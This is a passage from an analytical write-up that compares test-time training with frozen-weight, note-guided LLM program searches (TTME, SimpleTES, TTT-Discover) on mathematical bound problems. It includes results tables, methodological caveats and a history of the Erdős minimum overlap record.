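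- **Strategies** are ideas that have raised a score. The model compares each improved program with its parent, describes the change, and groups descriptions of the same idea. One note recommended that, when the largest value of a convolution occurs in several places, the program should average their gradients instead of choosing one place.

The model updates both sets of notes every two turns. Before sampling, it picks a strategy for each parent and turns it into a short instruction specific to that program. It uses this instruction in half of the attempts and the guidelines in all of them.

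TTME uses the archives and parent-selection rules of TTT-Discover and ThetaEvolve. The first six rows below use TTT-Discover's search and the last three use ThetaEvolve's.

| Model and problem | Training, published result | Frozen, no notes | Frozen, with notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Erdős (lower is better) | 0.380932 | 0.380957 | 0.380927 |
| Qwen3-8B, first autocorrelation (lower) | 1.50525 | 1.505242 | 1.504329 |
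| Qwen3-8B, second autocorrelation (higher) | 0.9472 | 0.944771 | 0.949248 |
| gpt-oss-120b, Erdős (lower) | 0.380876 | 0.380945 | 0.380862 |
| gpt-oss-120b, first autocorrelation (lower) | 1.50287 | 1.505966 | 1.502745 |
| gpt-oss-120b, second autocorrelation (higher) | 0.9591 | 0.953682 | 0.960784 |
| Distilled 8B, second autocorrelation (higher) | 0.9469 | 0.947375 | 0.948148 |
| Distilled 8B, third autocorrelation (lower) | 1.4930 | 1.519277 | 1.464224 |
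| Distilled 8B, matrix determinant (higher) | 0.5764 | 0.571085 | 0.579938 |

Searching with notes beat the published training result in all nine rows, which cover five problems. In the six rows with TTT-Discover's search, it did so within the first 25 of 50 turns. With Qwen3-8B, TTME used 83% to 85% less computation than training, including the calls that write and select notes. Its running time was 48% to 58% shorter, not counting evaluation, so the saving in total time could be much smaller on problems where each program can run for many minutes.

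With Qwen3-8B, even the frozen search without notes came close to training. It did very slightly better than training on the first autocorrelation inequality and slightly worse on the other two problems. The gaps were larger with gpt-oss-120b, where training beat the frozen search without notes on all three. Training may therefore help a strong model more than a weak one, though one would expect the opposite if training mainly corrected basic mistakes.

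### How far to trust the comparison with training

The weak point of the TTME study is its training column, because those scores come from the original papers while the scores in the two frozen columns come from new runs. The study also reports the share of valid programs in training with Qwen3-8B, so it must have had some data from training runs, but its results tables don't use scores from new ones.

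TTT-Discover's published runs sampled through Tinker, while the new runs used other software on different hardware. Yuksekgonul and colleagues describe a limit of 600 seconds for each mathematical program, and the new runs allowed 1,000 seconds. However, the TTME study, citing the released code, lists 1,000 seconds for TTT-Discover too, so it is unclear whether the published training runs had less time. Extra time can matter a great deal when the candidate program itself runs a long optimisation.

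The results also vary between experiments by more than some methods differ from each other. In the new runs, a frozen gpt-oss-120b with TTT-Discover's archive reached an Erdős bound of 0.380945. In the original experiments, the same model reached a better bound, 0.380906, with independent attempts and no archive. An archive is unlikely to hurt, so chance or the change of setup probably explains the difference of 0.000039, which is larger than TTME's lead of 0.000014 over training on that problem.

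Results also varied when Feng and colleagues reran TTT-Discover with Qwen3-8B. Their three-run averages were worse than the published results on all three problems, and the frozen search without notes beats those averages on two of them. The published results may have come from lucky runs, or the new training setup may have been slightly worse.

The comparison between frozen searches with and without notes is more reliable because both used the same software and limits. Notes improved all nine results, but each result comes from a single run. The notes also needed extra calls to the model, though both searches made the same number of attempts.

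One experiment tested the two kinds of note, guidelines and strategies, separately. On the Erdős problem, either kind alone gave almost the full improvement. On the first autocorrelation inequality with gpt-oss-120b, neither kind alone made much difference. The result was 1.505966 with no notes, 1.505981 with guidelines alone and 1.505644 with strategies alone, but both together improved it to 1.502745. The two kinds may work only in combination on that problem, or the full run may have been lucky.

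With Qwen3-8B, combining notes with training scored 0.944141 on the second autocorrelation inequality, below both the published result for training alone and the plain frozen search. Training might interfere with the model's ability to write or use notes. But this was a new training run, and without a new run of training alone for comparison, we can't tell whether the notes or the training setup caused the poor result.

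Both training and notes raised the share of programs that ran and earned a score. On the Erdős problem and the first autocorrelation inequality, they raised it by similar amounts. So part of what a model learns from training is probably how to avoid errors, and two dozen lines of notes may be enough to teach it that.

### SimpleTES and other frozen searches

SimpleTES is a stronger fixed-weight baseline than OpenEvolve. In *Evaluation-driven Scaling for Scientific Discovery*, Ye, Lin and colleagues (2026) applied it to 21 problems using gpt-oss models, and report new Erdős constructions that beat the earlier record. According to the software's page, WILL's *SimpleTES*, the search runs C chains in parallel, each with L steps. At each step it samples K candidates, keeps the best, and selects earlier results from the chain to include in the next prompt, for a total of about C × L × K evaluations.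 The chains keep separate histories, so an early success in one cannot draw the others towards it (*A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems*, 2026).

SimpleTES reached an Erdős bound of 0.380868, according to BestHub's summary, *Open‑Source Models Dominate 21 Scientific Discovery Tasks with SimpleTES*. That is slightly better than TTT-Discover's 0.380876, although SimpleTES never changed its model's weights during the search.

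However, Ye and colleagues later trained models on the histories of successful chains. These models searched more efficiently on problems they had seen, and on new problems they found solutions that the original models had missed. This agrees with ThetaEvolve's transfer result, but Ye and colleagues trained their models after the search, when one can choose the best histories and reuse the resulting model.

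Feng and colleagues ran SimpleTES and three other frozen searches (OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and independent attempts) alongside the two training methods. The table shows averages over three runs. The "best frozen" column gives the best result among the four frozen searches for each problem. SimpleTES had the best result, alone or tied, in 10 of the 12 cases.

| Problem | 8B: best frozen | 8B: ThetaEvolve | 8B: TTT-Discover | 14B: best frozen | 14B: ThetaEvolve | 14B: TTT-Discover |
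|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős (lower is better) | 0.381002 | 0.380999 | 0.380995 | 0.381009 | 0.383710 | 0.380979 |
| First autocorrelation (lower) | 1.50561 | 1.50649 | 1.50546 | 1.50819 | 1.51488 | 1.50608 |
| Second autocorrelation (higher) | 0.9458 | 0.9449 | 0.9463 | 0.9374 | 0.9351 | 0.9391 |
| Third autocorrelation (lower) | 1.4951 | 1.4942 | 1.4935 | 1.4879 | 1.6428 | 1.4592 |
| Circle packing (higher) | 2.63597 | 2.63597 | 2.63598 | 2.63546 | 2.62491 | 2.63598 |
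| Matrix determinant (higher) | 0.5776 | 0.5748 | 0.5809 | 0.5902 | 0.5867 | 0.5864 |

TTT-Discover beat the best of four frozen searches in 11 of the 12 comparisons. This is good evidence for the complete method, especially because the strongest frozen search could differ each time. Most margins with the 8-billion-parameter model are small, and Feng and colleagues caution that differences between averages don't establish statistical significance. Their table also has no frozen version of TTT-Discover's own search, so the advantage could come from its archive rather than from training.

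Training alone was not enough to beat a search with fixed weights. ThetaEvolve also updates the weights, but with the 14-billion-parameter model it did worse than SimpleTES on all six problems and worse than independent attempts on four. Its rewards have to be adjusted for each model and problem, and its training doesn't specifically favour the best attempt. On TriMul, training on the average reward also added little to a search with fixed weights.

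None of these averages account for the extra compute that training adds to each attempt. With the 8-billion-parameter model, SimpleTES was behind TTT-Discover by only 0.0005 on the second autocorrelation inequality and 0.0016 on the third. Giving SimpleTES twice the compute might close these gaps, but Feng and colleagues didn't test this.

*MLS-Bench* (2026) also tried both approaches on machine-learning research tasks, but its searches with fixed weights used Gemini 3.1 Pro, a closed model, so the training runs needed a different one. Both OpenEvolve and training kept or improved their scores on the visible settings, but their performance on hidden settings fell.

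### Who holds the records

The Erdős record has changed hands several times since TTT-Discover set it. The first entry in the table is a human construction.

| Date | Holder | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Jan Kristian Haugland | 0.380927 |
| 2025 | AlphaEvolve | 0.380924 |
| January 2026 | TTT-Discover | 0.380876 |
| March 2026 | Together AI | 0.380871 |
| April 2026 | SimpleTES | 0.380868 |
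| October 2026 | TTME with gpt-oss-120b | 0.380862 |

Together AI, a company that runs AI models for customers, published its bound in *erdos minimum overlap* (2026). Together AI's function and TTT-Discover's each have 600 pieces, while TTME's has 801. In June 2026, the reference page *Erdős minimum overlap constant* still listed TTT-Discover's bound as the best, so such pages can be out of date. The known lower bound, 0.379005, leaves room for further improvement.

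Two of the three later records came from models with fixed weights, so training isn't necessary to beat TTT-Discover's result. These records don't show which method is more efficient, though. The three later improvements together lowered the bound by 0.000014, compared with 0.000048 for TTT-Discover's alone. Researchers running the later searches could also learn from published methods and choose their budgets with a known target in mind.

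TTME also has the lowest published bound among these systems on the first autocorrelation inequality, at 1.502745 against TTT-Discover's 1.50287. Neither holds the record on the second. Wizwand's results listing, *Second Autocorrelation Inequality on ACI 2 (test)*, gives 0.96258 for ImprovEvolve in February 2026, ahead of AlphaEvolve's 0.96102. ImprovEvolve needed adjustments by experts to get that result, and reached only 0.9512 without them. TTME reached 0.960784, slightly below AlphaEvolve.

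Training has done better on the contest and kernel problems. With its trained guide, Guidance-TTT got a higher official score than SimpleTES or TTT-Discover on the production-planning contest ahc058. On TriMul, a public leaderboard entry is now faster than TTT-Discover's kernel, and Guidance-TTT's best kernel is almost as fast as that entry.
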